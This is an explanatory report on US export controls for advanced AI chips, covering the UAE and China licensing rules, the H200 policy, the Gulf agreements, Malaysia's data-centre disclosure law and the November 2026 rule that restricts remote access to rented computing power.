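Holland & Knight reports that the November rule imposes a new license requirement on the UAE, while Katten and A&O Shearman name only the other five countries.

The answer lies mostly in a rule from July 2026. BIS moved the UAE into a group of favored countries, Country Group A:5, which would normally have ended the license requirement for AI chips. But according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS kept the requirement and exempted the following recipients:

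- UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- two Emirati AI companies, G42 and Core42, until 6 April 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

The license exemption applies only if the recipient and every end user are on the list. A state-owned oil company in Abu Dhabi therefore needs a license, and so does a US company that BIS hasn't named, although that US company would be exempt in Malaysia. Unlisted companies can ask to be added, and the Commerce Secretary is supposed to decide within 30 days. G42 and Core42 must apply again if they haven't become US companies by April 2027.

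The July rule named the UAE in the license requirement for the weaker chips in 3A090.b. For the stronger chips in 3A090.a, BIS relied on the old worldwide requirement, which it deleted in November. Without a new clause for the UAE, the stronger chips would no longer have needed a license based on destination, while the weaker ones still would have. Holland & Knight describes such a clause, with an exception for preapproved recipients. The clause continues a requirement that already applied to the UAE, which is probably why other firms left the country off their lists of additions.

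### The H20 license and its reversal

The rules for China have developed separately and have depended on trade negotiations as well as chip performance. Nvidia sold about $4.6 billion of H20 chips there in the quarter that ended in April 2025. A license requirement imposed that month stopped further sales, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock and purchase commitments it no longer expected to use.

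In July 2025, Nvidia announced that the U.S. government had assured the company that it would grant licenses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. In August, President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from selling the permitted chips in China.

The payment's legal basis was doubtful. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export-control law forbids fees for license applications. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published any regulation to put the arrangement into effect.

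### The January 2026 policy for the H200

In December 2025, Trump said that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the United States would take 25% of the sales. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but larger and faster memory, and its total processing performance (TPP) is nearly seven times the H20's.

The BIS rule that followed in January 2026 allows case-by-case review for chips that are below two ceilings and were already on sale in the United States. The table compares four chips with these ceilings, using the makers' specifications where BIS gives no figure.

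| Chip | TPP (must be below 21,000) | Total memory bandwidth in GB per second (must be below 6,500) | Eligible on performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,370 | about 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | about 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | about 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | about 8,000 | No |

The memory ceiling makes up for TPP's weakness as a measure of how well a chip runs finished models. Both ceilings are just above the MI325X's figures, so BIS seems to have set them to fit existing products.

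The seller must also show that exports won't delay any order from a US customer for use in the United States or take factory capacity from chips meant for US users. This could be hard to meet when advanced chips are scarce, because one delayed US order might be enough to block a shipment.

A laboratory headquartered in the United States must test a sample from every shipment, on US soil. It confirms the chips' processing speed, memory and interconnect, which can show that a chip is an H200 but not who will use it. The laboratory may have no financial stake in the deal beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and exporters that use it then lose access to case-by-case review until they find another.

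BIS relies on promises and paperwork to control who uses the chips and the models trained on them. The Chinese recipient has to describe how it screens customers and secures the building, and the seller must give BIS a list of intended remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. If the recipient rents out the chips, the seller must also verify that no model weights trained on them will go to users not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese developer from publishing the weights of a model trained on rented H200s, as DeepSeek does with its models. It's hard to see how a seller in California could verify where the weights will go.

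The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes it should refuse shipments to China and Macau from other countries, and sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese company has a better chance of getting an H200 in China than through a foreign subsidiary.

Routing the chips through the United States also lets the government collect its 25%. The day after BIS released the rule, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, including the H200, with exemptions for US data centers and several other domestic uses. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip bound for China has to enter the United States for testing and incurs the tariff on entry. The tariff on a chip with a declared value of $30,000 would be $7,500. An import tariff avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes, at least in form.

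### Working out the volume cap

To apply the 50% cap on shipments to China and Macau, BIS compares the total TPP the seller has shipped there with the total shipped for US use. It counts shipments from the product's first US sale to the date of the application.

Suppose Nvidia has shipped 400,000 H200s for US use:

US total = 400,000 × 15,832 = about 6.33 billion TPP

Cap for China and Macau = 6.33 billion ÷ 2 = about 3.17 billion TPP

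Number of H200s = 3.17 billion ÷ 15,832 = 200,000

If Nvidia has already sent 150,000 chips to China, it can apply to send 50,000 more. Counting chips gives the same answer as counting total processing performance (TPP) because both sides of the comparison use the same chip model.

Because the count goes back to the first US sale, a seller could use up several years' allowance at once. After that, the cap grows only if US customers keep buying the same chip. Once they have moved from the H200 to newer models, China can't get more H200s, however large the overall US chip market becomes. On the most natural reading, a seller with a second eligible product would have a separate cap for it.

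### What China bought

Chinese companies have bought far fewer of these chips than US policy would have allowed. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, after the US government had resumed licensing the chip. That was roughly 1% of H20 sales in the quarter before the license requirement took full effect. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, attributed the lack of large orders to geopolitics and growing competition in China.

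Beijing had been discouraging purchases since the summer. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 could be tracked or switched off from abroad, and Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Bloomberg reported in August that officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D.

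Beijing's position on the H200 was less consistent. In mid-January 2026, Reuters reported that customs officers had been told not to let the chip in and that officials had told technology companies to buy it only when necessary. About two weeks later, Reuters reported that Beijing had conditionally approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. These reports rely on unnamed sources, and officials may have given different companies different instructions.

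Nvidia seems to have sold few H200 chips to China. In February 2026, the company told investors that Washington had approved small amounts, but that Nvidia had not yet earned any revenue from them and did not know whether China would let the chips in. An official statement in July still described H200 exports as "minimal". Beijing's guidance is the best explanation for the weak H20 sales, since Nvidia had licenses by then. For the H200, the American conditions may also have mattered, and the sales figures don't show how much each cause contributed.

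### Whether to sell

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated in August 2025 that China could be worth $50 billion a year to the company. Supporters of selling chips to China say the revenue would pay for American research and that a ban would hand the market to Huawei. They also want Chinese developers to stay dependent on US technology. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software system, and moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of code.

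Opponents reply that Chinese developers lack computing power more than anything else. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. The 400,000 H200s that Beijing reportedly approved would have a combined TPP of about 6.3 billion. Huawei reportedly planned to make 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, which would total about 7.7 billion. One round of purchases would have added about four-fifths as much computing power as a year's planned production of Huawei's leading chip.

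The effect of American sales depends largely on whether each imported chip replaces a Huawei chip or adds to China's total. If Huawei can already sell every chip it can make, as its shortages of memory and factory capacity suggest, American sales would mostly add to the total for now and do little to hold Huawei back. The argument for keeping China dependent on American chips is stronger over a longer period, because without those sales Huawei could use the extra customers to improve its software and pay for new factories. But the argument holds only if Beijing lets Chinese companies become dependent, and its guidance since mid-2025 suggests it will allow large purchases only while Chinese suppliers can't meet demand.

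## Building a data center abroad under government agreements

A company planning a data center abroad with 50,000 AI chips has to raise money, reserve electricity and sign up customers before it knows whether the United States will allow the chips to be exported. For sites this large, approval often depends on talks between governments, which may trade access to chips for investment, military cooperation or weaker ties with China.

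### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration tried to settle the question for every country with a single regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. One worry behind the rule was that Chinese companies could use large data centers outside China. In a ChinaTalk interview that month, Goodrich gave the example of YTL Power, a Malaysian company building data centers near Singapore. One of its sites was to hold a large Nvidia cluster, and GDS, a Chinese company, was operating the site across the street.

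The AI diffusion rule sorted countries into three groups. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists the allies. The middle group had about 120 countries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States of America*.

| Group | Examples | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies | Britain, Germany, Japan, Taiwan | No license needed |
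| Middle group | India, Israel, Poland, the UAE | License presumed approved, up to a national cap |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | China, Iran, Russia | License presumed refused |

The standard cap was 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 49,900 H100s

A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and security. Small orders did not count toward the cap. Any one recipient could get up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license.

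Large operators could avoid the cap by getting BIS's approval in advance. A company from the United States or an allied country could apply for universal status, which let it build almost anywhere with a single approval. It had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and it could put no more than 7% in any single country outside that group. A cloud company with a million controlled chips could therefore have placed up to 70,000 in the UAE.

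A company from the middle group could apply for national status, which covered named locations up to a set size. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) calculates that one approved company could have received more than six times the cap for its whole country. Competitors without approval would have had to race each other for what the cap allowed.

Approval came with published security conditions, including the US government's FedRAMP High standard for cloud systems. BIS's *Advanced compute resources* (2025) gave companies a year to meet three of these conditions and 120 days to comply with the rest of the rule.

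### Why the rule failed

When Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the rule, she said it would help keep the technology from adversaries while sharing its benefits with partners. Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025), and argued that it would weaken America's lead without improving security. Nvidia stood to lose sales, so its view of the security benefits deserves some caution.

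Partner governments objected to their place in the ranking. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in the top group, although goods move freely among all of them. On the day of the announcement, two European commissioners responded that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. Few countries in the middle group had close to 50,000 advanced chips, so most were offended by their ranking well before they could face a shortage.

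The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, the day the president arrived in Riyadh for a tour of the Gulf. BIS said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Mondaq reports that, two days before companies had to comply, Kessler told enforcement staff not to apply it. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) explains that in November 2026 BIS formally removed the country groups, the approved-operator program and a control on model weights.

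BIS has not replaced the national caps with new ones. It now relies on lists of countries where chips need a license, exemptions for named companies, and decisions on individual applications. The Diffusion Rule specified a cap for Malaysia. Today a site there might get far more chips than that cap allowed, or none, and the operator can't know how many until BIS decides.

### The Gulf agreements

The UAE negotiated the most favorable terms. In May 2025, it and the United States announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 is building the first large site there, Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle will operate. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a figure neither government published. A fifth of the chips would go to G42 and the rest to US companies.

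In return, the UAE promised to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. It had already pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

The first large licenses for Gulf companies came on 19 November 2025, a date that Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, records. The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. At 54,000 TPP per chip, each company's allowance was:

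35,000 × 54,000 = 1.89 billion TPP

This is about 2.4 times the Diffusion Rule's standard cap for an entire country. The total would double if Commerce was counting Nvidia's GB300 units, which contain two processors each. Microsoft said that month that it had separate licenses to ship chips equivalent to another 60,400 A100s to the UAE.

The July 2026 rule went further for G42 and its subsidiary Core42, giving them a temporary license exemption with no stated limit on quantity. BIS also said in the Federal Register that it intends to favor applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. Its reasons for the UAE's new status included military cooperation and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. According to Legal 500, BIS presumes approval for UAE buyers that still need a license.

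Saudi Arabia has a weaker position than the UAE. In November 2025, its crown prince raised the kingdom's pledged investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion, and the two governments signed an AI partnership. But the July rule covers only the UAE, so Humain still needs individual licenses.

| Term | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Chip numbers | The November 2025 limits for G42 and Humain | Any official total for either country |
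| Operators | The main companies | How they will divide the chips |
| Security and reporting | That conditions exist and BIS monitors them | The conditions themselves |
| Investment | The headline pledges | Any schedule linking investment to chip deliveries |

The Middle East Institute, a Washington research organization, wants Commerce to publish the security and reporting requirements to guide later deals. Publishing the details of a site's defenses could help an attacker, but publishing rules on ownership or reporting would pose little such risk. Unless those rules are public, outsiders can't tell whether G42 has kept its promises, and other governments don't know what they would have to offer.

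### The American AI Exports Program

The Trump administration also wants to sell complete AI systems abroad. A July 2025 executive order created the American AI Exports Program, and the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) set out how groups of companies could apply. A "full-stack" package has to cover five layers:

- hardware and infrastructure, such as chips, servers and cloud services
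- data preparation and labeling
- AI models
- security for the models and systems
- applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming

A package for Kenya, for example, might include Nvidia servers, Swahili data, an OpenAI model, security monitoring and software for hospitals. The group offering the package doesn't need a buyer when it applies.

The lead company must be American, with no foreign parent. Foreign companies can join unless they are from or controlled by a "country of concern" such as China. US owners must normally hold at least 51% of the company that owns the model. The program accepts some foreign open-weight models if a qualifying American company deploys and supports them, but it excludes Chinese ones such as DeepSeek's.

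The program also favors packages in which at least 51% of the hardware's value comes from American manufacturing. This target could be difficult to meet when TSMC makes the most expensive chips in Taiwan, but missing it does not automatically disqualify a proposal.

Commerce can make exceptions for a foreign "national champion", but only in its home market. Under such an exception, a package for France could use models from the French company Mistral, but a package for Spain could not.

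The government promotes selected packages to foreign buyers. It can also give priority to their license applications and refer the packages to federal lenders, but it doesn't guarantee a license, a loan or a sale. The main benefit for a data center would probably be a faster licensing decision from BIS.

The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (6 July 2026) reports that companies submitted 78 applications and promises a full review of each. Under the program's timetable, a complete application filed on the last day, 30 June, should have received a decision by about 19 September.

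### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a US-led initiative on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centers. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists the seven countries that signed the initiative's declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories, including the EU, whose signature the European Commission announced in June in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Taiwan supports the principles through a separate statement, according to Startmag's *All about Pax Silica*.

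Thirty-five countries have also signed a separate AI statement, which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation.

In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the signatories say they will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. They also intend to cooperate on investment security and on protecting sensitive technology. The text sets no chip quantities and no penalty for a government that does nothing.

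Membership did not protect Singapore from new restrictions. Singapore was a founding member, but less than a year later BIS added it to the countries where AI chips need a license because of the risk of diversion. Membership may still help a government get a meeting in Washington.

### What a site operator promises

The Gulf conditions are secret, so the best public guides to an operator's commitments are the Diffusion Rule's old requirements, the November 2026 rule and ordinary commercial contracts. The table lists typical terms, which vary by site.

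| Commitment | Typical promise | Who can check | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical security | Guards, restricted entry and an inventory of chips | The supplier or an outside auditor; BIS, if the host government agrees to a visit | The supplier stops deliveries, or BIS revokes the license |
| Cybersecurity | Compliance with a named standard | An independent assessor | The operator loses its certificate and any contract that depends on it |
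| Staff screening | Background checks on people who can reach the chips or control systems | An auditor with access to personnel records; the host government for police checks | The operator removes the person; BIS may act if the operator hid the problem |
| Ownership limits | No restricted-country parent, and notice of new owners | BIS, lenders and suppliers, using company records | The site may lose its exemption or license |
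| Customer checks | Identification of customers and their ultimate parents | The supplier; BIS can demand the supplier's records | BIS can fine the supplier or put the operator on the Entity List |
| Audit rights | Access to the building and records | Whoever holds the right under the contract or license | The supplier can suspend sales; BIS can treat a refusal as a warning sign |

BIS has an export control officer in the UAE, but US officials have no general right to enter a foreign building. The supplier is often better placed to inspect the site, if it is willing to challenge a paying customer. Staff screening is particularly hard to check from outside because local privacy and employment laws may limit what an operator can ask employees or share about them.

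The Megaspeed case shows that a suspected breach can do damage before a court has ruled. The United States was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had helped others avoid chip controls, which Megaspeed denied. In November 2026, BIS put seven companies on the Entity List, including Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix. In *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, Tan (2026) reports that Malaysia's investment agency will advise data centers not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. Tan also cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba at a YTL site in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

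On 12 November, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. But a week later, Malaysia was investigating the company, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Johari said he had yet to receive evidence of illegal reexports and that the government couldn't "simply accuse" tenants.

### Malaysia's disclosure rules

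In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits to export US-made advanced AI chips or move them through its territory. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) confirms the date. The permits give Malaysia some control over chips that leave the country, but it knows much less about the chips that remain there.

Johari announced on 12 November 2026 that Malaysia's government would require data centers by law to report their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) adds that he wants to know which operators and large cloud companies are behind each site. The government expects to introduce the bill in 2027. Of 117 approved projects, 55 were operating.

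Data centers would have to disclose only the chips under US export controls, so the law would serve US enforcement better than it would help Malaysia measure its own computing capacity. Electricity figures can't replace the missing chip data, because different chips and cooling systems use different amounts of power.

Customer names may be harder to collect than chip numbers. In late November, the ministry had no details of operators' Chinese customers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told the Malaysian newspaper The Star that most operators had signed confidentiality agreements. He said companies that rent out only space and power may not know who ultimately uses the computers.

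### The risk to lenders

Lenders finance a data center expecting customers to pay to use its chips. If BIS delays or refuses a license, the building may be finished but have no chips to run. On a $1 billion loan at 8% interest, a six-month delay would add $40 million in interest while the site earned nothing. Malaysia also plans to charge operators for electricity capacity they reserve but don't use, which would make the delay more expensive.

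The chips are weaker collateral for a loan than their price suggests. They lose value as newer models come out, and if a Malaysian operator defaults, the lender may need another license to sell them to a local buyer. Dechert advises lenders to check how much a project depends on particular customers and licenses, and to require updates when its owners or customers change.

Sites that were already supplying large amounts of computing power to restricted-country companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to obtain a license. Legal 500 notes that BIS has not explained what happens to a site that applies in time but has no license by that date. Serving such a site's main customer could become unlawful before the site repays its lender.

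### What host governments gain and give up

These arrangements have given the US government influence over companies such as G42, which once had close ties to Chinese suppliers. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company could not work with both sides. It removed Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese investments before it received large numbers of US chips. BIS can also partly see who uses the chips, which it couldn't do if the UAE bought from Huawei.

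The UAE has presented the bargain as a success. Its ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, called the November 2025 approvals "another milestone in the trusted and enduring partnership" (The National, *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia*, 2025). The country has received chips and a place among Washington's favored partners, but in return it has to invest heavily abroad, and its leading AI company is under pressure to become American.

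Malaysia has less bargaining power and a large stake in data centers, which made up 35% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Johari told data centers to comply with the November rule and said it would give investors "clear direction", while his ministry was asking Washington to explain it.

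Switching to Chinese chips is not an easy way to avoid US export rules. In May 2025, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere risked violating those rules. That month, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project using Huawei chips, but her office withdrew the remarks a day later.

European governments have more bargaining power because chipmakers everywhere depend on ASML. But *Pax Silica*, from the Spanish research organization Elcano Royal Institute, argues that Europe's lack of a common chip policy weakens its position. The Diffusion Rule, for example, offered ten EU members nearly unrestricted access to chips and capped the other seventeen. A government that negotiates alone may get its chips sooner, but it also makes it easier for Washington to set different terms for its neighbors.

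## Renting computing power to train a model

A Chinese AI company that can't buy Nvidia's best chips may still be able to rent time on them. It signs a contract with a data center in Malaysia, sends its data and training program over the internet, and downloads the finished model, while the chips stay in the data center. Until November 2026, lawyers generally treated such rentals as legal, even though selling the same chips to the same company would have required a US license.

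### Why renting was not an export

The export regulations apply to goods, software and technology that someone sends or releases. WilmerHale quotes January 2009 advice from BIS that a company providing computing capacity was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS confirmed this advice in 2014, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took the same view of programs that foreigners used on a US server but could not download.

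BIS's October 2023 license requirement for Chinese companies covered chips shipped "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not mention rental. If a Malaysian company bought chips for its own data center, the chips seemed to be "for" the Malaysian company, even if a Chinese company later rented them.

### Attempts to control rental

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of US cloud services would have had to make the same identity checks. The proposal would not have banned ordinary rentals, and it did not cover a Malaysian company renting out its own chips. Commerce had not finalized the proposal by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the reports on AI training.

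In May 2025, BIS warned that a supplier might need a license if it knew that a foreign cloud company would use its chips to train a model for a company from a restricted country, and knew that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The guidance also told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review. Ten megawatts can power roughly 7,000 H100s. The warning did not cover a Chinese company training an ordinary chatbot unless the supplier knew of a military use.

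Congress has considered a broader change, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The House passed versions in September 2024 and January 2026, but the bill has not become law. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate acts first.

The executive branch went ahead without the bill. BIS (2026) describes the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. BIS still has to interpret and enforce it.

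### How section 744.24 works

The new section 744.24 of the export regulations controls the rental of computing power by controlling the supply of chips to data centers. A company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer AI chips or servers if it knows they are going to a data center that gives, or will give, restricted-country companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" (total processing performance, summed across all the chips involved).

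The rule covers data centers everywhere outside the United States, including those that American companies run. It does not cover sites inside the United States, as National Law Review points out, because their chips have not been exported. A Chinese company might therefore be able to rent computing power in Virginia that it could not rent in Johor, unless another US restriction applied to it.

Under the export regulations, a supplier "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true. The supplier must ask what checks the data center makes on its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. A Singapore company with a 5% Chinese shareholder should appear in those checks, but that stake alone would not create a license requirement, which depends on where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.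 Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the requirement as covering companies merely located in a restricted country or owned from one. This seems to merge the license test with the broader questions the supplier must ask. Holland & Knight warns that BIS may consider control as well as ownership when it identifies the ultimate parent.

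BIS counts data centers together if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole", even if they are linked only digitally. An operator therefore can't stay under the limit by dividing a customer's chips between such sites.

It is less clear whether operators should add separate customers' chips together. WilmerHale describes a single total for all restricted-country companies at a site, while Katten advises operators to track each customer group. Two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would exceed the limit under the first approach but not the second. Until BIS clarifies this, using the single total is safer.

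**Indirect access.** According to Holland & Knight, BIS also counts access by a customer from outside the restricted countries if that customer trains models for a company from a restricted country, helps to train them, or provides models to such a company. Suppose a Tokyo company rents 2,000 H100s in Johor, trains a model and provides it to a carmaker in Shanghai. The data center operator has no Chinese customer, but the operator's supplier may still need a license. Read literally, this could also apply if the Tokyo company sold its model to a hundred buyers and only one was Chinese.

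An operator might buy 4,000 H100s for Malaysian banks and later offer 1,000 of them to a company in Shanghai. The chips stay in the same racks, but BIS treats the new use as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a license before it starts the service, even if another company imported the chips.

The rule excludes computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank, filter or suggest products or content. For example, ByteDance could use rented chips to choose which videos to show people, but the exclusion would not cover chips that also trained a chatbot. The supplier must report the customer, the computing power and the checks it made. According to Katten, BIS's introduction to the rule says operators serving recommender systems need a license after 90 days, but the rule itself exempts them.

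BIS reviews license applications for these rentals case by case, with no license exceptions, but presumes it should refuse sales of restricted chips to Chinese companies abroad. On paper, those companies therefore have a better chance of renting the chips abroad than of buying them there. Operators with existing services above the limit "face future export restrictions" if they miss the 17 February 2027 deadline for a license. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition such a license would lift. It is therefore unclear whether continuing without one would break the law or only put the operator's future chip supply at risk.

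The rule has applied to new shipments and new services since 19 November 2026. Some early news reports, including The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* and Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*, incorrectly said the whole rule would start after 90 days.

### The older 50% test

BIS also used the November rule to reinterpret its October 2023 control. BIS now considers chips to be "for" a restricted-country company if that company remotely uses more than half of a data center's computing power. This test has no minimum size, so a site far below 12 million TPP can fail it.

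| H100s at the site | H100s rented by one Chinese company | Over 12 million TPP | Over 50% of the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 300 | No | No |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | Yes | No |

Tom's Hardware reports that earlier in November, Nvidia told data center operators that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies. An operator that followed this instruction could pass the older test and still need a license under the new one, as the site with 10,000 chips does.

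### What an operator has to do

Combining the rule with Katten's advice gives an operator the following steps:

1. Identify each customer, its owners and its ultimate parent.
2. Ask what the customer will run, whether it will train models for anyone else, and who will receive them.
3. Add up the TPP available to restricted-country companies across all linked sites, and check whether any one of them uses more than half of a site.
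4. Write the limits into the contract, with a ban on unapproved resale and a right to audit, suspend or end the service.
5. Get a license before crossing the limit. For a recommender system, confirm that the exclusion applies and that the supplier has filed its report.
6. Repeat the checks when a customer changes owners or asks for more capacity, and keep records that chip suppliers can show to BIS.

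The clearest warning sign for a supplier is a data center that won't describe its customer checks, because BIS then presumes the supplier knows of a forbidden use. Katten also lists resellers who hide their customers, large clusters reserved for one customer, and affiliates under Chinese control. A recent spinoff deserves attention too, because BIS is concerned that companies could avoid the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs" (quoted in National Law Review).

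None of these signs proves a violation. Many ordinary customers reserve large clusters, and an operator can resolve the concern by establishing who will use the cluster and for what.

### How much training the limit allows

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them are just below the limit and 758 are just above it. Each chip can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. In practice, chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, and 40% of the maximum is a reasonable assumption for a well-run cluster. The daily total is then:

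758 × 989 trillion × 0.40 × 86,400 seconds = about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP

At that rate, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 386 days, and one of 10²⁶ FLOP takes more than ten years. The research organization Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. A company that stayed under the limit would need about two years to match that.

Much smaller jobs fit easily. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter (a number the model learns) and each token of training text:

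- **Fine-tuning**, or further training of a finished model: adjusting a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or less than half an hour.
- **Training a small model:** 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens require about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, or four weeks.
- **Serving users:** running a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 140 billion operations per token. Even at 10% of their maximum speed, 757 H100s could produce about 530,000 tokens a second, enough for some 10,000 people receiving answers at once.

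The limit also leaves a Chinese developer enough computing power to train a capable large model, even at a single site. DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, which have the same processor as the H100. The same training would take about five months on 757 H100s. The 2.8 million hours exclude DeepSeek's earlier experiments, and the best models have advanced a long way since V3.

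The results change if the developer uses shorter numbers. Halving the bit length allows twice as many operations under the same limit.

| Bits per number | FLOP per day at 40% | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.6 × 10²² | 386 days | 10.6 years |
| 8 | 5.2 × 10²² | 193 days | 5.3 years |
| 4 | 1.0 × 10²³ | 96 days | 2.6 years |

Training with 4-bit numbers requires newer chips such as the B300, because the H100 has no 4-bit mode. The real gains would be smaller than those in the table, since some training steps still need numbers with more bits. DeepSeek did much of V3's training with 8-bit numbers, so the 8-bit row at least describes an established method.

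A developer could also rent unconnected sites from several operators. Ten sites with 700 H100s each would together be fast enough to perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about six weeks. In ordinary training, however, the chips have to exchange results every few seconds, and connecting the sites to do this would probably make them linked data centers. Unconnected sites are still useful for separate jobs, such as testing designs, generating training data or serving users.

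Some training methods also let groups of chips work separately and exchange updates only once every few hundred steps. Google DeepMind researchers demonstrated one such method, DiLoCo, in 2023. If a customer transferred the updates between operators itself, it's unclear whether their data centers would count as linked, and each operator would see only its own share of the training.

Another gap is that the limit applies to the combined speed of the chips, regardless of how long a customer uses them. A customer can use 757 H100s for three years without triggering section 744.24, but using 758 for one afternoon would exceed the limit. BIS may have chosen speed because an operator can count chips more easily than it can measure a customer's calculations.

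### Whether BIS had the authority

The 2018 law lets the government control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. Critics can argue that renting out a computer is none of these, as BIS advised for years. WilmerHale adds that BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because the agency thought it needed a new law.

BIS's best reply is that the rule still regulates chips. Export controls have long depended on what a buyer will do with an item, and a data center's use of chips includes serving its customers. The Legal 500 takes the middle position that the rule narrows the 2009 advice without entirely reversing it.

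The reply is strong for a new shipment, because BIS can clearly refuse to let a chip leave the United States for a use it considers dangerous. It is weaker when a foreign operator already has the chips and accepts a new customer, because no chips move and the operator may never have dealt with an American company. BIS then has to rely on its broad definition of an in-country transfer.

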